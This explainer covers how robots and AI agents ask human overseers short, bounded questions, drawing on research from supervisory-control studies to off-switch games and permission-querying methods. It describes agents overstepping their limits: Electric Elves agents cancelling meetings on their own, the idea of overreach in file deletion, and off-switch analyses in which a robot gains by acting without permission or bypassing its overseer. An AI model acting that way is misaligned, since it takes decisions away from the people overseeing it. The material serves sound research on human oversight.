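# Short, high-level questions from automated systems to human overseers

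## What a bounded question to an overseer is

Robots, driverless cars and software agents can carry out long tasks without a person controlling them, but most still reach points where a person has to decide something. In one arrangement, the system asks a short question with few possible answers, receives the answer, and continues on its own. Engineers have studied such divisions of labour since the 1970s, first for remotely operated vehicles and more recently for robots and software agents that run on language models.

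*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. Two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot's planner, a large language model, drafts several possible next steps and discards the unlikely ones. More than one step remains, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. The person picks the plastic bowl, and control software turns that choice into movements of the arm.

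The *overseer* is whoever answers the system's questions and may permit or refuse its actions. A *bounded query* is a question subject to a limit on how many questions the system can ask, how long they can be or what answers are possible. It concerns a *high-level choice*, which is a decision about a goal, plan, interpretation or permission that leaves execution to the system. For example, the overseer decides which bowl goes in, while the system controls how the gripper closes and what path the arm takes.

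### The five parts of a query

Every query of this sort has an *asking rule*, the test the system uses to decide whether to ask or act alone. The kitchen robot asks when a statistical filter leaves more than one candidate step. Another system might weigh the burden of interrupting the overseer against the expected harm from a mistake. When the rule favours asking, the system hands the decision to the overseer, which is called *escalation*.

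Rules that rely on the system's confidence need *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used the word more broadly, for the match between one model's picture of the world and either the truth or another model's picture. One of his measures of the mismatch is the sum, over all possible states, of q log(q/p), where p is the probability the model gives to a state and q is the reference probability. The sum is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a state that may be the true one, and Sheridan points out that Bayesian updating cannot raise a zero probability, whatever evidence arrives later. A robot that gave zero probability to the plastic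 bowl would therefore have no reason to ask about it.

The query also has content and a set of permitted answers. The content is the question and whatever comes with it, such as a camera image or a list of options. The kitchen robot's planner writes up to four candidate steps, and the software adds a fifth entry, "an option not listed here". The person sees only the entries that pass the filter and picks one. If none of these entries is right, the person halts the robot. If the fifth entry is shown and is the right one, the person supplies the missing step.

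The *fallback* is what the system does while it waits for an answer, or if none comes. It hardly matters in the bowl example, because Ren and colleagues assume accurate human help when they prove how often the robot will succeed, but it matters a great deal on a public road. *Fleet response*, by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes a car that may ask a remote worker which lane a set of traffic cones closes. The car keeps control and goes on deciding for itself while it waits.

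Finally, the wording of a question often leaves unclear what the answer authorises. The answer "the plastic one" clearly allows the robot to put that bowl in the microwave. It is less clear whether the robot may also move the metal bowl out of the way, or assume plastic tomorrow without asking. *Overreach* is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. A software agent overreaches if it gets permission to delete one file and then empties the folder, or if it deletes a file it had no permission to touch and never asked about.

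### Four kinds of query

A system can ask for a fact, a choice among options, permission, or approval of a plan. In a *permission request*, the system asks the overseer to allow or refuse one action before it runs. In *plan approval*, the overseer accepts a whole plan before its steps run. The table compares each kind of question with two older arrangements: remote control, in which the person performs the task through the machine, and monitoring, in which the machine works and the person watches for trouble.

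| Kind of query | Example | The person's part under remote control | The person's part under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a fact | Is this lane closed? | Steer the car past the cones | Notice that the car is entering a closed lane |
| Choice among options | Which of these two bowls? | Guide the arm to the plastic bowl | Notice the gripper closing on the metal bowl |
| Permission request | May I delete this file? | Delete the file or leave it | Notice the deletion in time to stop it |
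| Plan approval | Shall I carry out these six steps? | Carry out the six steps | Notice any step that goes wrong, whenever it comes |

These kinds of question differ in how much the person decides. When the system asks for a fact, it still decides what to do with the answer. When it offers a choice, the person decides, but only among the options the system has listed. When it asks for permission, it has already chosen an action, which the person can veto. Plan approval applies that veto to many actions at once, which reduces interruptions, but the person has to approve the later steps before seeing the circumstances in which they will run.

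Real questions are not always easy to classify. "Can I drive through?" is phrased as a request for permission, but a robot may need a fact about an image, namely whether the thing ahead is solid.

Bounded queries most often replace monitoring, whose drawbacks engineers have long known. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge (1983) examined the same problem in process control, where designers automate the routine work and expect the operator to take over when conditions turn abnormal. A system that asks questions relieves the person of watching, but the person then hears only about problems that the system has recognised as problems. If the kitchen robot reached for the metal bowl with full confidence, it would not ask first, so only someone who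 was watching could catch the mistake.

### Levels of automation

The best-known early account of how a person and a machine can share a decision is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so Sheridan and Verplank set out a range of arrangements between manual control and full automation. The usual version has ten levels, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints in a condensed wording from 2000.

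At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterward, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether.

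Level 3 is a choice among options, and level 5 is a permission request. Level 6 is nearly the same request with the opposite fallback. If the overseer doesn't respond, the system holds the action at level 5 and carries it out at level 6, though the message on the screen might be almost identical.

Johnson and colleagues complain that the short list lost much of the original, a three-page table that showed the person's and the computer's actions separately, with arrows between them. The table's title limited the scheme to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly corrected this by applying the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Shneiderman (2020) objected to the single scale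 and proposed treating the degree of automation and the degree of human control as two dimensions, so that a design can aim for high levels of both. Bounded queries are an attempt at this, in which the machine does nearly all the work and a person keeps firm control of a few decisions.

A more important gap for this subject is that the levels describe how much of a decision a machine leaves to its operator, but don't cover a machine that works alone for an hour and then asks a question. As Johnson and colleagues read the original table, only the person could request options, so the person began each exchange and had an implied duty to keep watch.

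### Collaborative control

Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made that reversal in *Collaborative Control* (1999). In their design, the robot makes requests of the human, whom it treats as an imprecise and limited source of information, like its other noisy modules. By 2001 they had the system running on small wheeled robots, which an operator drove from a handheld computer.

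In an office test, the researchers put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle, and the robot stopped, sent the operator a camera image and asked whether it could drive through. The operator saw that the cat was cardboard and answered yes, and the robot drove on.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, list ten questions that the robot could ask. Seven took a yes or a no:

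- whether it could drive through what the image showed
- whether an object was a rock, in which case it would stay where it was
- whether to switch motion control back on
- whether to switch its safeguards back on
- whether to disable the safeguards after a stop for collision danger
- whether the operator could come over and help with stalled motors
- whether the operator could come over and help when it was in danger of rolling over

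The answers to the other three were numbers: a top speed for cluttered surroundings, and new safety thresholds after a stop for high temperature or low battery power. None of the ten resembles a request to approve a plan. Two are requests for physical help, which the four kinds above do not cover.

The software also gave each type of operator an accuracy rating out of 100, with novices at 30, scientists at 50 and experts at 100. Each question had a minimum rating. The request to disable the safeguards required 100, so on these figures only an expert would have received it. Requests for help with stalled motors or a likely rollover had a minimum of 0 and could go to anyone. The ratings were assumptions about each type of user, and the software did not update them based on the answers it received.

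Several parts of the robot could generate questions at once. A program called the query manager collected them, put the urgent ones first and delivered one when the operator signalled that he was free. Each question had an expiry time, and the manager discarded any that passed it before delivery. Since an answer might never come, the designers required the robot to keep itself safe by avoiding hazards, checking its own condition and shutting down into a safe state if necessary. The robot could also keep trying to solve the problem on its own.

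The robot in Fong, Thorpe and Baur's *Robot, asker of questions* (2003) had two fallbacks for unanswered questions, and its users could not always tell which one applied. Eight volunteers each drove it around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour, while the researchers faked overheating and motor stalls to trigger questions. Some questions disappeared when their time ran out, and one volunteer learned only after the session that she had missed several. In other cases, the safeguards kept the robot still until the driver responded. One man assumed that a new command would cancel any pending question, and could not understand why the robot so often did not carry out his commands.

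### Three ways to bound a query

Designers can limit how many questions the system asks, how long each question is, and how many answers it allows. Each limit saves the overseer some effort but has a drawback.

The experiences of those eight volunteers support limiting the number of questions. One of them, whom Fong and colleagues call Picard, was steering through a narrow passage when the robot asked about temperature, the way ahead and speed in quick succession. He answered the first two questions, complained about the third, and then ignored the robot until it would no longer move. Another, "Janeway", answered the temperature question by setting the threshold "really high so I won't be bothered again", which also removed much of the safeguard. Part of the trouble was a poor rule for when to ask. Battery voltage swings during turns, so the robot repeatedly asked about low power, and one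 driver came to regard the blinking light as spam.

The study observed eight people under staged faults, with an interviewer beside them, so it cannot show how common such reactions are. These reactions are an early example of what writers on software agents call *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention of people who must answer many permission requests. Capping the number of questions protects attention, but whenever the cap blocks a question, the system must either decide alone or leave a task undone.

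Short questions are quick to read but easy to misjudge. When the robot asked "Can I drive through?" and showed a camera image, one volunteer could not tell what it proposed to drive through, or where. The designers had assumed the image would make the question unambiguous. Fong and colleagues concluded that the image needed marking up, perhaps with an outline of the obstacle or the intended route, which would add context without lengthening the question.

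Limiting the possible answers to each question can increase the number of questions an overseer has to answer. Sheridan measured knowledge by the drop in entropy, or uncertainty, between having no expectation and having a definite one. Singling out one of four equally likely states takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one of sixteen takes 4 bits. A yes or no supplies at most 1 bit, so an overseer would need to answer at least four yes/no questions to convey as much as a single choice from sixteen equally likely options.

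Some replies cannot be expressed as answers to yes/no questions, however many the system asks. Suppose the kitchen robot had asked, "Shall I put the metal bowl in the microwave?" A "no" prevents the fire but does not indicate whether the robot should use the plastic bowl, move the food to a plate, or leave the microwave alone because the person misspoke and meant the fridge. The person needs to say that the robot has asked the wrong question, which a yes/no format does not allow. Ren and colleagues included the halt and the "option not listed here" in their design for such cases.

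A longer menu only partly solves this, because the system still writes the menu. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other cannot independently check what was left out. An overseer who chooses between two bowls may never learn of a third in the cupboard. Free-text answers would let the overseer mention the third bowl, but the system would then have to interpret an ordinary sentence, and it asked its question because of an ordinary sentence about "the bowl".

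## The theory of when to ask

Every question takes some of the overseer's time and attention, so a system should ask only when the answer is likely to save more than it costs. The simplest asking rule needs four numbers. Let q be the probability that the system makes an error if it acts alone, and L the cost of that error. Let c be the cost of a question, and h the probability that the overseer answers it wrongly, which leads to the same loss L. Acting alone costs qL on average. Asking costs c every time, plus an average of hL for the overseer's mistakes. Asking is therefore cheaper when

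(q − h)L > c.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of deleting the wrong file, which would cost $100, and asking an overseer costs $3. Acting alone costs $10 on average. Asking costs an average of $3 + $100h, where h is the overseer's chance of being wrong, so asking is cheaper only if h is below 7%. An overseer who is wrong 8% of the time is more accurate than the agent, but asking her raises the average cost from $10 to $11.

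Both error rates have to describe the decision at hand, because averages can hide most of the benefit. Suppose the agent's 10% error rate is an average: it errs on 2% of easy decisions, which make up four in five, and on 42% of hard ones. If the overseer errs 2% of the time on both, asking every time gives an expected loss of 5 per decision. Asking only about the hard ones reduces this to 2.6, but the agent has to be able to tell which ones they are. The overseer's error rate may vary as much as the agent's, and designers can't assume a value for it, so experimenters have measured it in people who answer permission requests.

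DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set h to zero because in their model the right answer is whatever the person prefers. An agent should then ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is 97% in the file example. They prove that no other threshold does as well for a perfectly calibrated agent, and that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss. An agent that overstates its confidence by 5 percentage points would delete the file with only a 93% chance of being right, for an expected loss of 7, compared with 3 for asking. One that understates it by 5 points could never report more than 95%, so it would ask about every file. The eight language models they tested behaved as if their thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%.

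### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The inequality assumes that the system has to do the task, but often it could also leave the task alone. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out this three-way choice for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. For each message, LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and fill one in.

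The calculation starts from p, the probability, given the text of the message, that the user wants the service. Each of the three options has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. As p goes from 0 to 1, each option's expected value follows a straight line from the second value to the first, and the best option at any p is the one whose line is highest.

Suppose acting is worth 1 to a user who wants the service and 0 to one who doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0 to the first user and 1 to the second. Asking is worth 0.8 to the first and 0.7 to the second. With these invented values, the program should do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the service, is below 0.27, ask when p is between 0.27 and 0.78, and act when it is higher. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6 and 0.5, the program should ask only when p is between 0.45 and 0.56.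 If questions annoy the user a little more than that, the program should never ask.

Horvitz trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer to make its offer when a message was longer. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it could show the relevant week, which was less precise but didn't require a question. Horvitz reports timing data from several users, but no test of whether the thresholds saved them any work.

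If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited for a while, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted the service. Doing nothing is a good fallback here because leaving the calendar unopened does no harm.

### Waiting for the answer

Silence does more harm when other people are waiting. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this problem with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used for its own meetings. Each person had an agent that tried to predict whether that person would arrive on time and could tell the other agents to delay or cancel the meeting.

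In the first version, each agent learned from past examples when to decide alone and when to hand the decision to its user. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers then had the agent decide alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. That helped at first, but the agents made some serious mistakes when they ran around the clock. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director and, another time, volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

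A fixed time limit on waiting suits some situations much better than others. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, but an hour on a handheld device. If a user is equally likely to reply in any given minute, as the researchers' model assumes, the chance of an answer within five minutes is 63% at the workstation and 8% on the handheld. An agent that waited only five minutes for a handheld user would therefore nearly always make a decision that it had judged the user should make.

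Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that the system follows until somebody makes the decision. They write H for handing control to the human, A for the agent deciding, and D for a change of schedule that buys time. H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". HDA means "ask, postpone the meeting if no answer comes, then decide alone if there is still none". The expected value of asking and waiting is

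∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt,

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision made then, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. A longer strategy has a separate term for each stretch of time, with the reply rate and decision quality of whoever is in control.

Under the model, the agent should take back control and decide alone when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If losses grow at a steady rate and the user is equally likely to reply in any minute, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit is therefore justified only if losses accelerate or a reply becomes less likely as time passes. Gaining extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it makes no difference if the user is about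 to answer or won't answer at all.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of several strategies for meetings of different sizes, assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. In their table, the user participates actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
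|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from the assumption of exponential growth and mean little in themselves. The bottom row is more informative. It shows that when the user is away and a roomful of people is waiting, asking first is worth no more than deciding alone, because the agent can't wait long enough for a reply.

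The working system used a Markov decision process, a method that computes the best action for every state the agent might be in. Each state was defined by details including the time, the user's location and earlier postponements. The researchers limited each meeting to three postponements. Users could add their own rules, for example that the agent must ask instead of acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

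Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the change, the agents never repeated the four serious mistakes. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The researchers were among the users and ran no comparison group using the old design, so the results are better evidence that one-off handovers fail than that the new strategies were the best available. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

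Waiting also changes the effect of higher stakes. In the basic inequality, a larger L always favours asking, provided the overseer is more accurate than the system. When Scerri et al. raised the cost of keeping colleagues waiting, the agent asked in more situations at first, then in fewer. It decided alone at low costs because its mistakes mattered little, and at high costs because a slow reply would have been worse than relying on its own poor judgement.

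### Deciding at each step whether to ask

A system can also delay asking while it finds out whether it needs help. Mathematicians call this a stopping problem. At each step, the system either asks or continues and learns a little more. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this to a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through its answer. The small model never gets the task back, whereas a system that sends a bounded query to a human overseer regains control once the person answers.

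At each step, the small model updates its probability that the finished answer will be right. One signal it might use is how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words, since a wide spread often accompanies a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, a signal that is three times as common in right answers as in wrong ones triples the odds of success, so a probability of 60% rises to about 82%.

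At the end of the answer, the small model should hand over the task if its belief is below s − c/L, where s is the stronger model's success rate and c is the cost of escalation. This is the basic inequality with s in place of 1 − h and the small model's belief in place of 1 − q. Before the end, handing over also saves the remaining steps, which raises the threshold, but continuing brings more evidence, which lowers it.

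Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks of 40 steps each. The small model started with a 60% chance of success, and the stronger one succeeded 90% of the time. The penalty was 0.15 for handing over a task and 1 for an error. A simple rule compared handing over now with finishing alone, ignoring the value of further evidence. Its threshold started at 0.83. Under this rule, the small model handed over 62% of the tasks after one step and 68% in all, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. The optimal rule, computed backward from the last step, had a threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, when the threshold jumped to 0.75. Under the optimal rule, the small model handed over only 40% of the tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were right, with less computation.

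A single fixed threshold, tuned in advance, reached 95.8% at the same cost, so most of that improvement didn't require the full calculation. The full calculation's 96.0% is also inflated, since it exceeds the stronger model's own 90%. Shaikh attributes this to the assumption that the stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

Calibration affected the results more. For decisions at the simple rule's threshold, Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using estimated probabilities is at most L times the average gap between the estimate and the correct probability. With L at 100 and an average gap of 0.05, the extra loss is at most 5 per decision. In another simulation, Shaikh gave some of the failing tasks the signals of success. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of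 47%, because it was confident about the misleading ones.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen coding model. The smaller one solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. Escalating from the smaller to the larger partway through a task, using a fixed threshold, solved 74.7%, and the two models together generated slightly fewer words and symbols than the smaller one had alone. That count makes escalation look more efficient than it is, because it ignores the extra computation the larger model needs for each word or symbol. The test also covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks, and it did not use the optimal rule.

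The same test shows how much an average value of h can mislead. The larger model failed on 19% of all the tasks, but on 44% of those that the smaller one had failed. Overseers may also fail more often than their average if the questions that reach them are the hard ones. Unlike a stronger model, people can become less willing to answer with each question, as happened in Fong and colleagues' robot trials. A fixed penalty per question does not account for this effect.

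### Why an uncertain system gains by asking

These calculations show when a cooperative system should ask, but not why a system that pursues an objective would let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this second question with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action. It can carry out the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

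Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows what she wants allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer at rate e, she blocks some good actions and lets through some bad ones, and asking is worth 6 − 14e. Once e reaches 3/7, or about 43%, asking is no better than having the robot switch itself off.

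In the next table, the payoffs are the same, but the robot is more certain that the action is good. The last column gives the error rate at which asking stops being better than the robot's best alternative.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect overseer | Ask an overseer who errs 10% of the time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
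| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting for the answer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only when the human never errs. Waiting also helps only if the human's choice is related to the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would amount to choosing randomly between acting and stopping, which could never beat the better of the two.

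The human may make mistakes more often in some cases than in others. In one version of the game, she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 10, she would block the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −20 action only 12% of the time, and asking her would be worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

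A system is sometimes right to act without waiting for a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the robot judges both its own certainty and the human's reliability, so a robot that is wrongly certain has the same reason to bypass an imperfect overseer as it would if its certainty were justified.

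The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. If each question lowered the payoff by 3, asking in the first example would be worth 3 − 14e, and the break-even error rate would fall from 43% to 21%. The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that a system may do better by sometimes acting without permission, even when asking carries no penalty and the overseer is perfectly rational.

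In their example, an agent has obtained code to delete a user's files. The agent can tell whether the code is meant for version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, which is worth −5, while code for 1.0 merely fails on 2.0, which is worth −1.

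If the agent always asks "May I run this?", the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by running the 1.0 code without asking and asking only about the 2.0 code. Always asking does worse because the yes/no request leaves out which version the code is for. If the agent could add "this code is for version 1.0", the user would get every case right, the average would rise to 2, and the agent could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational overseer. Partial communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but under the best policy the agent may ask less often than it would with no communication.

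### Approval-directed agents

The robot in the off-switch game tries to produce outcomes that the human values, and asks because it is unsure which outcomes those are. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of agent in his 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*. For each available action, the agent predicts how highly the overseer would rate it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to actually rate each action, so one person could oversee many decisions. If the agent predicts that the overseer would disapprove of disabling its off switch, it leaves the switch alone, even if disabling it would lead to an outcome the overseer would like.

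The agent needs some real ratings to learn what the overseer approves of, and questions are one way to get them. An answer about one file can improve the agent's predictions about similar files later, so a question can be worth asking even when the decision at hand would not by itself justify interrupting the overseer.

Asking is also an action that the overseer can rate. Suppose the agent predicts a 90% chance that the overseer would rate a deletion 8 out of 10 and a 10% chance of a 0, for an average of 7.2. If it expects "ask first" to get 7.5, it asks. With a 97% chance of an 8, the deletion would average 7.76, and the agent would go ahead. Nobody has to set c or L separately, because the overseer's ratings already reflect how tiresome the question is and how bad the loss would be. The agent's predictions still need to be well calibrated, because it won't ask about a deletion if it is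 wrongly almost certain that the overseer would approve.

The overseer's own understanding sets another limit. In Christiano's chess example, an approval-directed program would make the moves the overseer considers good, which may not be the strongest. Asking more questions about the moves wouldn't fix this, because the same overseer would answer them.

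## The theory of which permissions to ask for

An agent that has decided to ask for permission still has to choose which permissions to ask for. A household robot might open doors, cross carpets and move boxes on a single errand, and ruling on every object could take the user as much effort as running the errand herself. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) work out which few permissions such a robot should request. Their agent may change only the features that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it can ask her one question, about at most k features.

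A feature is one aspect of the world's state, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. *Free* features are those the agent knows it may change, such as its own location. *Locked* features are those it knows it must leave alone, such as whether a priceless vase is intact. All others are *unknown*, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says whether it may change them.

The *safely-optimal policy* is the best plan that changes no locked or unknown feature. To find it, the agent uses a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Electric Elves used for meetings. The agent calculates how many times it should expect to take each action in each state to maximise total reward, with that number set to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

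If the user ignores the question, the robot treats the silence as a refusal and falls back on this policy, the best route it already knows to be safe.

### Discarding irrelevant questions

In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. On the quickest route, it would cross a clean carpet and dirty it. The other routes go through door 2, which is closed. On the way there, the robot can push box 1 or box 2 aside, or lose time going around them. The robot doesn't know whether the boxes hold anything fragile, but the user would. The building also has a box 3 and a door 3.

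To find out which features matter, the robot plans for imaginary answers. It first assumes that the user would permit everything. The best plan is then to cross the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of possible questions. If she refused the carpet, the best plan would be to move box 1 and open door 2, so both go on the list too. If she refused the carpet and box 1, the robot would move box 2. If she also refused box 2, it would walk around the boxes and open the door. No combination of refusals produces a plan that touches box 3 or door 3, so the robot never asks about them.

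The four features on the list allow 16 combinations of refusals, but the robot doesn't need to calculate a plan for each. If an extra refusal covers a feature the current plan doesn't change, the plan stays the same. This removes 11 of the 16 calculations, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure still finds every plan that could turn out to be best.

### Choosing the question with the smallest worst-case regret

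If the robot can ask about only one or two of the four features, it has to compare questions before it knows the answers. Zhang and colleagues compare them by *regret*, the amount by which another question of the same size could have turned out better. For each question, the robot calculates the largest regret that any combination of user wishes and rival question could produce. It then asks the question whose largest regret is smallest, called the *minimax-regret query*.

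In symbols, let Q be the set of features in the question and C the set that the user would really permit. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best plan that changes only free features and features in both Q and C. The worst-case regret of Q is

R(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum covers every possible C and every rival question Q′ about k features. The robot asks the Q with the smallest R(Q).

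The paper gives no values for the routes, so these are invented. Suppose crossing the carpet is worth −5, opening the door and moving box 1 is worth −7, opening the door and moving box 2 is worth −8, and opening the door alone is worth −10. Without any permission, the robot takes a long detour worth −20.

| The robot asks about | Worst case: the user would permit only | Best rival question leads to | This question leads to | Regret |
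|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Door | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| Door | Carpet | −5 | −20 | 15 |
| Carpet and door | Door and box 1 | −7 | −10 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Door and box 1 | −7 | −20 | 13 |
| Door and box 1 | Carpet | −5 | −20 | 15 |

If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet, because that question has a worst-case regret of 10, compared with 15 for asking about the door. The −7 route doesn't count toward either question's regret, because it needs two permissions and a question about one feature can't obtain both.

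If the robot can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which gives a worst-case regret of 3. Asking about the carpet and box 1 is much worse, because permission to move the box is useless if the robot can't open the door.

These calculations don't account for how likely each answer is. That is reasonable for a robot in an unfamiliar house, but it wastes information when the probabilities are known. Suppose users permit dirty carpets 30% of the time and open doors 90% of the time. Asking about the carpet gives an average of −20 + 0.3 × 15 = −15.5, and asking about the door gives −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11. The door is better on average, but minimax regret still selects the carpet. Zhang and colleagues ran some tests with probabilities, and their method did well except when permission was very likely or very unlikely. But they describe a single probability for all the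 features, which leaves out cases like this one, where the probabilities differ.

Large problems have too many possible questions to check one by one, so the robot skips those that cannot be the best. Once it has found that asking about the door and box 1 risks a regret of 15 because the question omits the carpet, it can reject every other pair that omits the carpet. It also adds a feature to its candidates only when the imagined adversary would exploit a question that omits it. If 100 carpets have a clear order of preference and the robot can ask about two, it needs to consider only the best three. In some other layouts, it has to evaluate every pair.

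Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot always had a carpet-free route, but generally did better by crossing carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, which became much slower as the question included more features.

A greedy method, which keeps adding the features that most reduce the current worst case, often found the best small questions but fell behind on larger ones. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even a random question did well. Careful selection therefore helps most when the robot can ask about several features but far from all of them.

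### Asking until a safe plan turns up

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has, such as the −20 detour. If every route disturbs something, the robot has no such plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has permission for a complete plan or can prove that no safe plan exists, in which case it tells the user. The method aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, so the robot now needs an estimate of how likely the user is to grant each permission.

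In one example, two routes share a feature and then diverge. Suppose both cross the same carpet and then go through different doors. The user permits the carpet with probability 0.5 and each door with probability 0.6. A robot that picks the most likely route and asks about its most likely permission starts with a door and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the carpet takes 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

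To find such questions in general, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the permissions each route needs, here {carpet, door A} and {carpet, door B}. If the user has refused at least one permission on every route, no safe plan exists. The other contains the minimal sets of refusals that would block every route, here {carpet} and {door A, door B}. If the user has granted at least one permission in each of these sets, the robot has a safe plan.

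The robot scores each feature by the share of each list that an answer would settle, weighted by the chance of that answer. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 for a yes and 0.5 × 2/2 for a no, or 0.75 in total. Each door scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the carpet.

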